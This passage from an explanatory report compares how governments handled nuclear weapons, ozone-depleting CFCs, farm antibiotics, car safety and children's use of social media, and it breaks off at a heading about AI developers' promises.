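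In July, while the talks went on, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. A few days before the vote, Soviet physicists started their first reactor. They tested a bomb in August 1949, well within the ten years that Franck and colleagues had allowed.

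Some of Baruch's contemporaries, including Acheson, thought his demands about punishment and the veto had ruined a promising plan. Those demands made it easier for the Soviets to refuse. But Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, and the original plan would also have put foreigners in charge of Soviet mines and left the United States with the only bombs for years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs early on. The plan's technical design was good, but neither government was willing to go first.

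### The treaties of the 1960s

Governments eventually agreed on narrower limits. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive fallout over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Fallout was a public harm that scientists could measure, including in children's milk teeth. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, for an agreement to stop nuclear tests. That summer, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and outlined a worldwide network of at least 160 monitoring stations to detect tests.

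Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from abroad with its own instruments. The negotiators left out underground tests, which are easier to confuse with earthquakes, because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States had come down to seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered two or three.

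The treaty reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. A UN scientific committee estimates that the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and fell to about 0.005 by 2000. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, since both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, almost all of them underground.

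The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 partly achieved the older goal. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspection of their plants, while the five that had them promised to negotiate about disarmament. This is close to the system that Acheson's committee had thought nearly hopeless, and it has worked better than they feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today.

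Historians give the scientists some of the credit for these treaties, though they disagree about how much. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, argues that scientists helped to create the public pressure that pushed reluctant leaders towards the test ban. Matthew Evangelista stresses private contacts between American and Soviet scientists, especially at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. Marc Trachtenberg treats the 1963 treaty mainly as part of a settlement between the great powers over Germany, in which keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany mattered more than limiting fallout. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev.

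These accounts are partly compatible. Scientists showed the harm and worked out which tests a treaty could monitor, and political leaders decided when to sign. But the treaties came at least 18 years after the Franck Report and owed much to other scientists and to a harm the report had not emphasised, so they are weak evidence that the warnings of 1945 worked.

### The chemists and the spray can

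The ozone warning came from Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, who had no part in developing or selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, had developed the gases in 1928 as a safe replacement for the poisonous ones then used in refrigerators, and by the early 1970s companies also put them in spray cans and foam. Molina and Rowland investigated where CFCs went after release and published their findings in Nature in June 1974.

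CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere over many years. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms (Cl), which react with ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another. A single atom can repeat the cycle about 100,000 times. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

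In September 1974, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, Molina and Rowland called for an end to the release of CFCs. The demand was clear to anyone who made or sold the gases, and governments could put it into law without first deciding how dangerous a particular CFC was. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, had to decide how dangerous each kind of experiment was.

The chemical industry replied that the theory was unproven, which was true at the time, and that regulation should wait. DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market, promised Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health. It repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements the following year. This was another conditional commitment, and DuPont alone would judge whether the evidence was good enough.

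Many American shoppers switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants before the government acted, and in 1975 the household products company S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. In 1978 the US government banned nearly all CFC sprays, which had accounted for roughly half of the country's CFC use. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, but most of Europe did not. Companies everywhere kept using the gases in refrigerators, foam and electronics, and world production, which had dipped in the late 1970s, was growing again by the mid-1980s. By then DuPont had wound down its search for substitutes because it thought further regulation was unlikely.

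### From the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their research station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this ozone hole. Two months earlier, governments had signed a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs, and they now began to negotiate limits. In 1986 DuPont and the main American industry group endorsed an international limit. They expected the United States to regulate anyway and did not want rules that their European competitors would escape.

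On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole, though flights over Antarctica were gathering the decisive measurements that month.

Three senators asked DuPont to keep its promise, and on 4 March 1988 the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused because he did not think the evidence justified drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, although the protocol required countries to cut them only by half.

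DuPont also had good commercial reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell profitable substitutes once all its competitors had to give up CFCs too. The timing suggests that the new evidence mattered, but the company would have found it much harder to act on that evidence in 1975, when it had no substitute for most uses and no assurance that its rivals would follow.

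### How the protocol works

The protocol gives each government a limit on what its country produces and consumes. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from the records of a few factories and the customs service without inspecting every refrigerator. The negotiators expected to revise the limits and did so quickly.

| Meeting | Target for richer countries | Other changes |
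|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs by the late 1990s | Ten years' grace for poorer countries |
| London, 1990 | End CFC production and consumption by 2000 | A fund for poorer countries, which would finish by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End them by 1996 | Limits on some of the substitutes |
| Kigali, 2016 | Gradual cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | Later schedules for poorer countries |

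Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for a gas it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the richer and most of the poorer countries. The new limits then bind every member without fresh ratification. Adding a new gas takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. Governments added HFCs this way. These gases replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Scientists review the evidence every four years, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) credits continuous monitoring with supporting successive revisions.

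Members may not trade in the listed gases with countries outside the treaty. Otherwise, a country could have stayed out, attracted the factories that members were closing and sold their output back to members. Under the rule, an outsider would lose its main customers and suppliers, and would lose more trade as more countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett argues that this rule did more than goodwill to bring countries in. It corresponds to a penalty in the game of the three racing companies that is large enough to make holding back the better choice, except that each country imposes it simply by refusing to trade.

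Poorer countries objected that they had caused little of the damage and would have to pay for new equipment. China and India stayed out of the treaty until its richer members agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs. Every country in the treaty must still cut its ozone-depleting chemicals, but richer countries bear much of the cost. In November 2026 governments agreed to provide the fund with $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

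### What happened to the ozone layer

Every country has ratified the protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that members have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined since about 2000 by roughly a third relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a bulletin from WMO, the UN's weather agency. The bulletin also cites the 2022 UN assessment, in which ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level under current policies by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The UN panel has since issued the executive summary of its next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

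The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year can mislead because it depends partly on the weather, so the amount of chlorine and bromine in the air is a better measure of the treaty's success. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, and that its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, averaging 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes this to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. Its scientists still expect recovery later this century, and Paul Newman of the University of Maryland estimates that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

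Researchers have to use models to estimate the Montreal Protocol's effect on health, because nobody can observe a world without the treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the protocol and its revisions will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

The treaty still has gaps. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators exempted CFCs and similar gases that factories use up in making other chemicals, assuming that only 0.5% would escape. The paper projects losses of 3.6% for the rest of the century, which could delay recovery outside the polar regions by six to 11 years, according to a summary in IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. At the November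 2026 meeting, governments could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. By then, however, they had made progress on HFCs, whose world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### Why the outcomes differed

Four explanations are common for why governments agreed to control CFCs but not atomic weapons: CFCs had few producers, substitutes existed, governments could check compliance, and no country's military security depended on CFCs. The test ban is a useful third case because it concerned the same weapons and rivals as the Baruch plan but partly succeeded.

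| | The bomb, 1946 | Tests above ground, 1963 | CFCs, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | One country | Four countries, three of which signed | A small group of chemical companies |
| Substitute | None that the rivals would accept | Underground tests | Ready for spray cans, in development for most other uses |
| Verification | Foreign ownership of mines and plants | Each side's own instruments | Production and trade records, air samples |
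| Loss if a rival cheats | Possibly a war | A modest military advantage | Some sales |
| Result | No agreement | Testing moved underground | Production almost ended |

The number of producers explains the least about why control of CFCs succeeded and control of the bomb failed. Only one country had the bomb in 1946, and control still failed. Having few CFC producers did make negotiation and record-keeping easier, but in both cases future producers mattered as much as existing ones. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946 and would not promise never to build one. China and India had small CFC industries and hundreds of millions of people who would soon want refrigerators, but they joined the agreement once the fund existed.

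The availability of substitutes explains more, particularly the order of events. CFCs were given up first in spray cans because shoppers already had alternatives, and both sides accepted the ban on testing nuclear weapons above ground partly because they could still test underground. But a substitute doesn't have to exist before the agreement. In 1987 nobody was selling replacements for most uses of CFCs in refrigeration, and the prospect of a treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing them. The closest thing to a substitute for the bomb is protection by an ally that has one, which may be why West Germany and Japan were willing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

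Verification determined how far the 1963 treaty could go, and proposals for international pacing of AI also depend on it. Imperfect verification was enough for the Montreal Protocol, which relies mainly on what governments report about themselves. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making the banned gas CFC-11 again. They traced much of it to eastern China, where the authorities closed illegal factories, and emissions fell. The cheating had lasted several years, but this was tolerable because it could delay the ozone layer's recovery but could not decide a war, as cheating on an arms agreement might. Good verification does not guarantee agreement, either. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan had the strictest system of the three, which was one reason the Soviet Union rejected it.

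Military rivalry seems to matter most, but only in the narrow sense of how much each side stands to lose if the other cheats on a particular agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union were still Cold War rivals in 1987, and both signed the protocol, with a clause that let the Soviet Union finish factories it had already planned. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits, mostly cancer deaths avoided, worth about $3.6 trillion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. Such distant benefits are hard to value, but even if the estimate was ten times too high, the United States would have done better to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. In 1946 neither government believed it would be better off giving up the bomb whatever the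 other did.

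## Duties left with users and later moved: antibiotics, cars and social media

Shoppers helped protect the ozone layer by giving up spray cans, but governments did not rely on them alone. With antibiotics, cars and social media, governments and companies relied on users for decades, telling patients to take the right dose, drivers to be careful and parents to watch their children. Later, lawmakers and courts also gave duties to farmers, manufacturers and technology companies. Road deaths then fell substantially, as did antibiotic use on Dutch farms. It is too early to say whether harm from social media has fallen too.

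### Fleming's careless patient

Near the end of his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), Alexander Fleming, who discovered the drug in 1928, warned that doses too small to kill bacteria can make them resistant. He feared that once anyone could buy penicillin in a shop, "the ignorant man may easily underdose himself" (quoted in *The discovery of antibiotics*, a web page by ReAct, a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance).

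Fleming gave the example of a hypothetical Mr X, who has a sore throat and takes too little penicillin to kill his streptococci but enough to make them resistant. He then infects his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies when treatment with penicillin fails. Fleming held Mr X primarily responsible for her death because he had used the drug negligently. Fleming's moral was that people who use penicillin should use enough.

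Unlike the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, Fleming proposed a remedy and said who should carry it out. But he gave the task to the patient, who had little ability to do it. Mr X can't see his bacteria and doesn't know the right dose, and somebody else suffers if he gets it wrong. If the danger begins when shops sell penicillin to anyone, a government may be a better choice, because it can stop them. Britain did so with the Penicillin Act of 1947, which required a prescription, and the US Congress passed a general law on prescription drugs in 1951.

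For decades doctors told patients to finish every course of antibiotics, even after they felt better, for much the same reason that Fleming gave. In 2017 the infection specialist Martin Llewelyn and his colleagues argued in the BMJ that there was little evidence for this advice in most common infections. Tuberculosis is an exception, because stopping treatment early does breed resistance. Longer courses also give the harmless bacteria on a patient's skin and in the gut more time to become resistant, so some patients who followed the advice may have made the problem slightly worse.

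Prescription laws moved much of the duty to use antibiotics responsibly to doctors, who know more than patients but have a similar conflict of interest. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis and has a worried patient gains by prescribing, while the harm from resistance falls mostly on strangers. In 2016, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere estimated that at least 30% of the antibiotics prescribed in American doctors' offices and clinics were unnecessary.

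### Targets for Dutch farms

Fleming's warning about underdosing did not mention farmers. From around 1950, they added low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster, which was underdosing on a far larger scale than any one patient's. A British government committee recommended in 1969 that farmers stop using medically important drugs in this way, but the European Union did not ban all antibiotic growth promoters until 2006. Even then, farmers could give whole herds antibiotics to treat or prevent disease.

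Dutch farmers were among the heaviest users of antibiotics in Europe. After doctors found resistant bacteria spreading from pigs to farmers, and researchers found other resistant bacteria on chicken meat, the government set targets for cutting sales of farm antibiotics. Sales were to fall from their 2009 level by 20% by 2011, 50% by 2013 and 70% by 2015.

Under a national target, each farmer can wait for the others to cut antibiotic use, so the Dutch also made individual farms answerable. Each farmer had to work with one regular vet, and every prescription went into a database. According to the European Medicines Agency, the Netherlands has monitored each farm's use against benchmarks since 2011. An independent body, the SDa, sets the benchmarks, and farms above the action threshold have to reduce their use. The SDa also compares vets with one another. Since 2013, vets have had to test whether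 an animal's bacteria are susceptible to certain drugs that are important for treating people before using them.

Antibiotic sales fell by 76.4% between 2009 and 2023, to 117 tonnes, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Decline in antibiotic resistance in animals is levelling off*. Farmers met the target of a 50% cut on time but needed several extra years to reach 70%. The SDa's *Het gebruik van antibiotica bij landbouwhuisdieren in 2025* reports that sales fell by another 6.9% in 2025.

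Progress is uneven. PoultryMed's *Dutch Poultry Sector Faces Setback as Broiler Antibiotic Use Surges in 2025* (2026) reports that antibiotic use in chickens raised for meat rose by 24.7% in a year, and that 56% of conventional farms were above the action threshold. This is a bad result, but the regulator knows which farms to visit.

Resistance in farm animals also fell substantially after 2009 and then stabilised, according to Wageningen University & Research's *We aim to reduce the number of structural high volume users*. *NethMap One Health 2025* (2025), from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, adds that resistance to the antibiotics most essential for people is now uncommon in animals because vets use those drugs only in exceptional cases. This meets the definition of a working mitigation, since most farmers followed the rules and exposure measurably fell.

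An effect on human deaths is much harder to find. RIVM found that in 2024 *Staphylococcus aureus*, which can cause skin infections, was more often resistant to first-choice antibiotics in the Netherlands than in earlier years. Resistance comes from hospitals, ordinary prescriptions and travel as well as from farms. Resistance in people might have risen faster without the farm rules, but nobody has measured that.

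GRAM, an international research project, estimated in The Lancet in 2024 that antibiotic resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths worldwide in 2021 and played some part in 4.71 million. It forecast 1.91 million direct deaths a year by 2050. Between 1990 and 2021, these deaths fell by more than half among children under five, mainly because fewer of them caught serious infections, but rose by more than 80% among people over 70. The Dutch policy shows that a government can cut antibiotic use on farms quickly once it monitors each farm, but a country of 18 million people has little effect on the global total.

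### Cars and the law of 1966

The people who warned about cars were outsiders, and they offered remedies. Some doctors and engineers thought that the traffic safety movement, which blamed drivers, missed half the problem. Even if a driver's mistake caused a crash, a second collision inside the car often killed people, when the driver's chest hit a rigid steering column or a passenger's head hit a metal dashboard. Manufacturers could make both safer even if people's driving didn't improve.

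In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader made this case to a wide audience in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised to Nader before a Senate subcommittee. The scandal helped a bill that already had support, and on 9 September President Johnson signed it into law as the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The act required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles. Manufacturers had to certify that their cars met the standards and tell owners about defects. From 1968 new cars needed seat belts and steering columns that collapsed in a crash.

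On the same day, Johnson signed a second law that pushed states to improve driver education, licensing and roads. The government therefore gave manufacturers a new duty while still holding drivers responsible.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency that grew out of these laws, publishes the death rate for each year.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Average yearly fall since the previous row |
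|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9.35 | |
| 1966 | 5.50 | 2.6% |
| 1986 | 2.51 | 3.8% |
| 2006 | 1.42 | 2.8% |
| 2023 | 1.26 | 0.7% |

The rate began falling long before 1966, so the law can't have caused the whole decline. But the rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, and then fell faster over the next 20 years than over the previous 20. Much else changed in that time. States opened thousands of miles of motorway, which is safer per mile than ordinary road. Congress lowered the speed limit in 1974, ambulance crews learned to do more at the roadside, and campaigners won tougher laws on drink-driving.

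Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency, tried to isolate the vehicles' contribution and estimated in 2015 that safety technology had saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of them, but belts work only when worn. In 1983, 15 years after the standard took effect, about 14% of Americans wore them. New York passed the first state law requiring adults to buckle up in 1984, other states followed, and about nine in ten people in front seats now wear belts. Saving these lives depended on manufacturers to install belts, states to require their use and drivers to wear them.

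Two critics thought the emphasis on manufacturers was a mistake. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit and endangered pedestrians. Most later studies found a much smaller effect. Leonard Evans, who spent his career researching safety at General Motors, pointed out that road deaths fell by only 16% in the United States between 1979 and 2002, while they fell by about half in Britain, Canada and Australia. He blamed an American preoccupation with vehicles over drivers' behaviour. His employer had an interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is fair because those countries had similar cars and stricter enforcement of traffic laws.

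### Builders with regrets

The warnings about social media came from people who had built it. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said at a public event in November 2017 that its founders had set out to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. He said likes and comments gave users a small reward that kept them posting, and that the inventors had understood they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology and had done it anyway. He added, "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains," but did not say what anyone should do about it.

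Chamath Palihapitiya, who had been in charge of user growth at Facebook, spoke to students at Stanford the same month. He said he felt "tremendous guilt" and thought the company had made tools that were damaging the way society works. His remedy was for people to take a hard break from them. He hardly used Facebook himself and did not let his children use it. After his remarks made the news, he wrote that he believed Facebook was a force for good in the world.

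Both men had left the company years earlier, so they had causal responsibility but no longer had authority over the product. Palihapitiya left the duty with users, much as Fleming did. His own family was unusually well placed to carry it out because he knew exactly how the product worked. A teenager whose friends arrange everything on Instagram gives up much more by leaving than his family would.

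In 2013, Tristan Harris, then a product manager at Google, circulated a slide presentation urging colleagues to respect users' attention. Google made him a "design ethicist", but he later said that little changed, and he left to campaign full time. He wanted companies to design for "time well spent" rather than for how long people used their products. This placed responsibility on the companies, but there was no measure of time well spent that an outsider could check.

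The companies soon took up his language. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg promised to make time on Facebook "time well spent" and changed the news feed to favour posts that people discussed with friends and family. Later that year Apple and Google gave phone owners tools to track and limit their own use, so a campaign about design partly ended up giving users another task. A user who reaches the limit on an iPhone can dismiss it with a tap.

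In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on documents from Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook. She testified to the Senate in October. According to internal memos, Facebook staff had warned that the 2018 change to the news feed rewarded outrage, because angry posts draw comments. In a 2019 slide, the company's researchers had written that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls.

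The figure is weaker than it sounds because it came from girls who already felt bad about their bodies and who reported the effect themselves. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. But Haugen had shown that the company was studying the risk while telling the public little about it. She also asked Congress for a specialist regulator, access to data for outside researchers, and liability for companies' choices about how to rank posts.

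### Parents, moderators and Section 230

Until then, the law had mostly left children's safety to their parents. A US law of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. Most platforms responded by forbidding younger children to join and asking each new user for a date of birth, but a child could get in by entering a false one. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), found that in 2024 many large services still only asked new users to state their age.

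Users could report bad posts, and moderators decided whether to remove them. Many moderators worked for contractors and spent their days looking at violence and abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Moderators also couldn't address what Parker had described, because they could remove posts but couldn't change the endless feed or the notifications that woke children at night.

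Injured users could seldom sue social media companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of what its users post. The victim of a libellous letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if someone posts the same letter on Facebook, the victim can generally sue only the writer. Courts soon applied this protection even to services that knew about a harmful post and left it up.

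There were good reasons for Section 230. In 1995 a New York court had held an online service liable for a user's post partly because it moderated its message boards, so a company could protect itself by not moderating at all. Section 230 removed that incentive, and it still protects small forums that could not afford to be sued over users' comments. But it also left the companies most able to reduce harm with little liability for it. In the terms Felstiner and colleagues use for disputes, people could name the injury and blame the company, but a court would usually throw out the claim.

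### Australia's minimum age

Australia gave the duty to the platforms. The *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) requires certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. Parliament did not define those steps. *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of parliament by Fraser and Griffiths, explains that Parliament left the guidelines to the eSafety Commissioner, who heads the regulator.

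The duty took effect on 10 December 2025. The regulator thought it covered ten services, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. A company that fails to take reasonable steps faces a fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about US$34.5 million), according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty.

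eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) gave the first figures, reporting that companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. One child can have several accounts, or open a new one the next day, so the number of accounts removed measures the companies' activity better than children's exposure.

The regulator also surveyed children and their parents just before the law took effect and again about three months later. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the results for 803 children aged 10 to 15.

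| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who said that most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell much less, partly because children can watch YouTube or TikTok without logging in. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or in how they spent their time offline, and 65.4% thought the law had not affected them at all. Some had moved to other services. The share using Pinterest, which the law did not then cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%.

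These results can't yet show whether the law works. The survey had no comparison group of children not covered by the law, and the children were a few months older by the second round, which would tend to increase their use. eSafety also argues that the law can't have an effect yet because so many platforms have not applied it properly. Half the children who still had accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, 18.2% said it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37.1% had claimed to be 16 or over. Few had needed a more sophisticated method, such as software that hides a user's location.

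A study in the British Medical Journal found that 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were using social media three months after the law took effect, according to Reuters' *Australia PM* (2026). Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) cites data from August in which teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point.

The companies say they are complying. Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in the first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. In August, Meta publicly called for a single age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, which would leave the checks mostly to Apple and Google. This would relieve Meta of the task, but one check for each phone could also be cheaper and less intrusive than a separate check for each app, which might make Apple and Google the least-cost avoiders.

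Enforcement has been slow. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the regulator said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine and give the regulator stronger powers to demand information. Albanese and Wells, the prime minister and the communications minister, wrote in *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law* that "Social media companies have a social responsibility." Stanciuc reports that by 20 October the commissioner was preparing a case against the five services but had not filed it. No company had paid a fine under the law in its first ten months.

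The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, complains in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) that the regulator enforcing Australia's under-16 social media ban would be able to force third parties to produce documents. Reddit and a campaign group told the High Court in November that the law restricts political speech, while the government called it a modest measure to reduce harm, according to Reuters' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026).

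In *Speaking to the Strengthening Enforcement for Social Media Minimum Age Bill* (Scamps, 2026), the member of parliament Sophie Scamps argues that the law removed the companies' obligation to make their services safe for children. A 13-year-old who claims to be 18 gets the adult version, with none of the protections for younger users.

Parliament partly answered her on 25 November 2026 by passing a second law, a digital duty of care. Online services must take measures to keep their users safe, as Jacqueline So (2026) explains in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. Those that fail to prevent foreseeable harms can face multibillion-dollar fines, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The government had proposed a maximum fine of A$109 million. The Greens had it raised to 5% of a company's worldwide earnings, Punjabi Jagran's *Strict online safety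 laws passed in Australia* (2026) reports, which is large enough to matter to Meta or Google. The duty covers how a service treats people as well as whom it lets in. The law is only days old, so its effect on harm is unknown.

### The American verdicts

American lawyers got around Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of what users posted. The law protects a company from liability for somebody else's video, but it less clearly protects the company's own decision to play the next video automatically. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash at more than 100 miles per hour. Judges later let many claims about addictive design go ahead on similar reasoning. Nader had made the same argument about cars when he focused on the design of the steering column instead of the driver's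 mistake.

The first two juries to reach verdicts in this wave of cases both found against the companies. On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about children's safety on its services, and set penalties of $375 million. The next day a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their services since childhood, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

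In June the judge in Los Angeles refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the companies were liable for designing their services to be addictive. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), so a higher court may still decide that Section 230 or the constitutional right to free speech bars such claims.

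Meta's share of the $6 million is less than it earned every 15 minutes in 2024. The verdict matters more as a guide to the thousands of similar claims that families, school districts and states have brought. If a large share of them succeed, redesigning the product may become cheaper than defending it. Meta had already begun making changes under pressure in September 2024, when it started moving teenagers on Instagram to accounts that are private by default. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Parents still have a role, but they no longer have to find the safer setting themselves.

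None of this measures harm to users in general, because a jury decides whether a company injured one person, and that person can have a strong case even if most users are fine. The evidence for users in general is mixed. In the best-known experiment, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, a real but small gain, and the experiment excluded children. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not establish that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it saw potential for harm to some of them.

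The effect of seat belts was easier to measure, because everyone agreed on what a road death was and the agency could count them each year. Even if a social media platform obeys every new rule, no one can tell whether children are better off unless researchers get the data that Haugen asked Congress to open.

### What users can do better

Users still control some risks more directly than companies or regulators can. About 30% of American road deaths in 2023 involved a drunk driver, and a safer steering column does not stop anyone from driving drunk. A mother knows whether her son is being bullied or is just bored, but a company could learn this only by watching him more closely than most families would like. Renee Jones, whose son was originally a plaintiff in the Australian case, told reporters that she was "fiercely afraid" of what social media could do to the young. According to ABC News,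 she still opposed the law because she wanted her son to learn to recognise the dangers for himself.

Rules for makers and sellers also have drawbacks, which usually fall on users. The agency estimated that safety standards added an average of $839 to the price of an American car in 2001. That seems a small price for the lives saved, but a poor family might have preferred to decide for itself. Age checks require adults as well as children to prove their age, sometimes with a photograph or an identity document. Prescription rules can be deadly where there are few doctors. GRAM estimated that better treatment of infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, more than twice the 39 million it expects resistance to cause directly in those years.

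These arguments are strongest when users can see the danger, can avoid it and would suffer most of the harm themselves. A sober adult choosing whether to wear a seat belt meets all three conditions fairly well. Mr X met none of them, and a 12-year-old looking at a feed designed to hold her attention meets only the third.

Even for seat belts, regulators had to learn how much responsibility they could take from drivers. Most new American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts, which was one way for manufacturers to meet a federal safety standard. Drivers hated the device. Some found that a bag of shopping on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and many had the device disconnected. In October 1974, Congress barred the government from requiring it. The state laws of the 1980s, which left buckling up to the driver, worked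 far better.

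## What AI developers promise to do themselves

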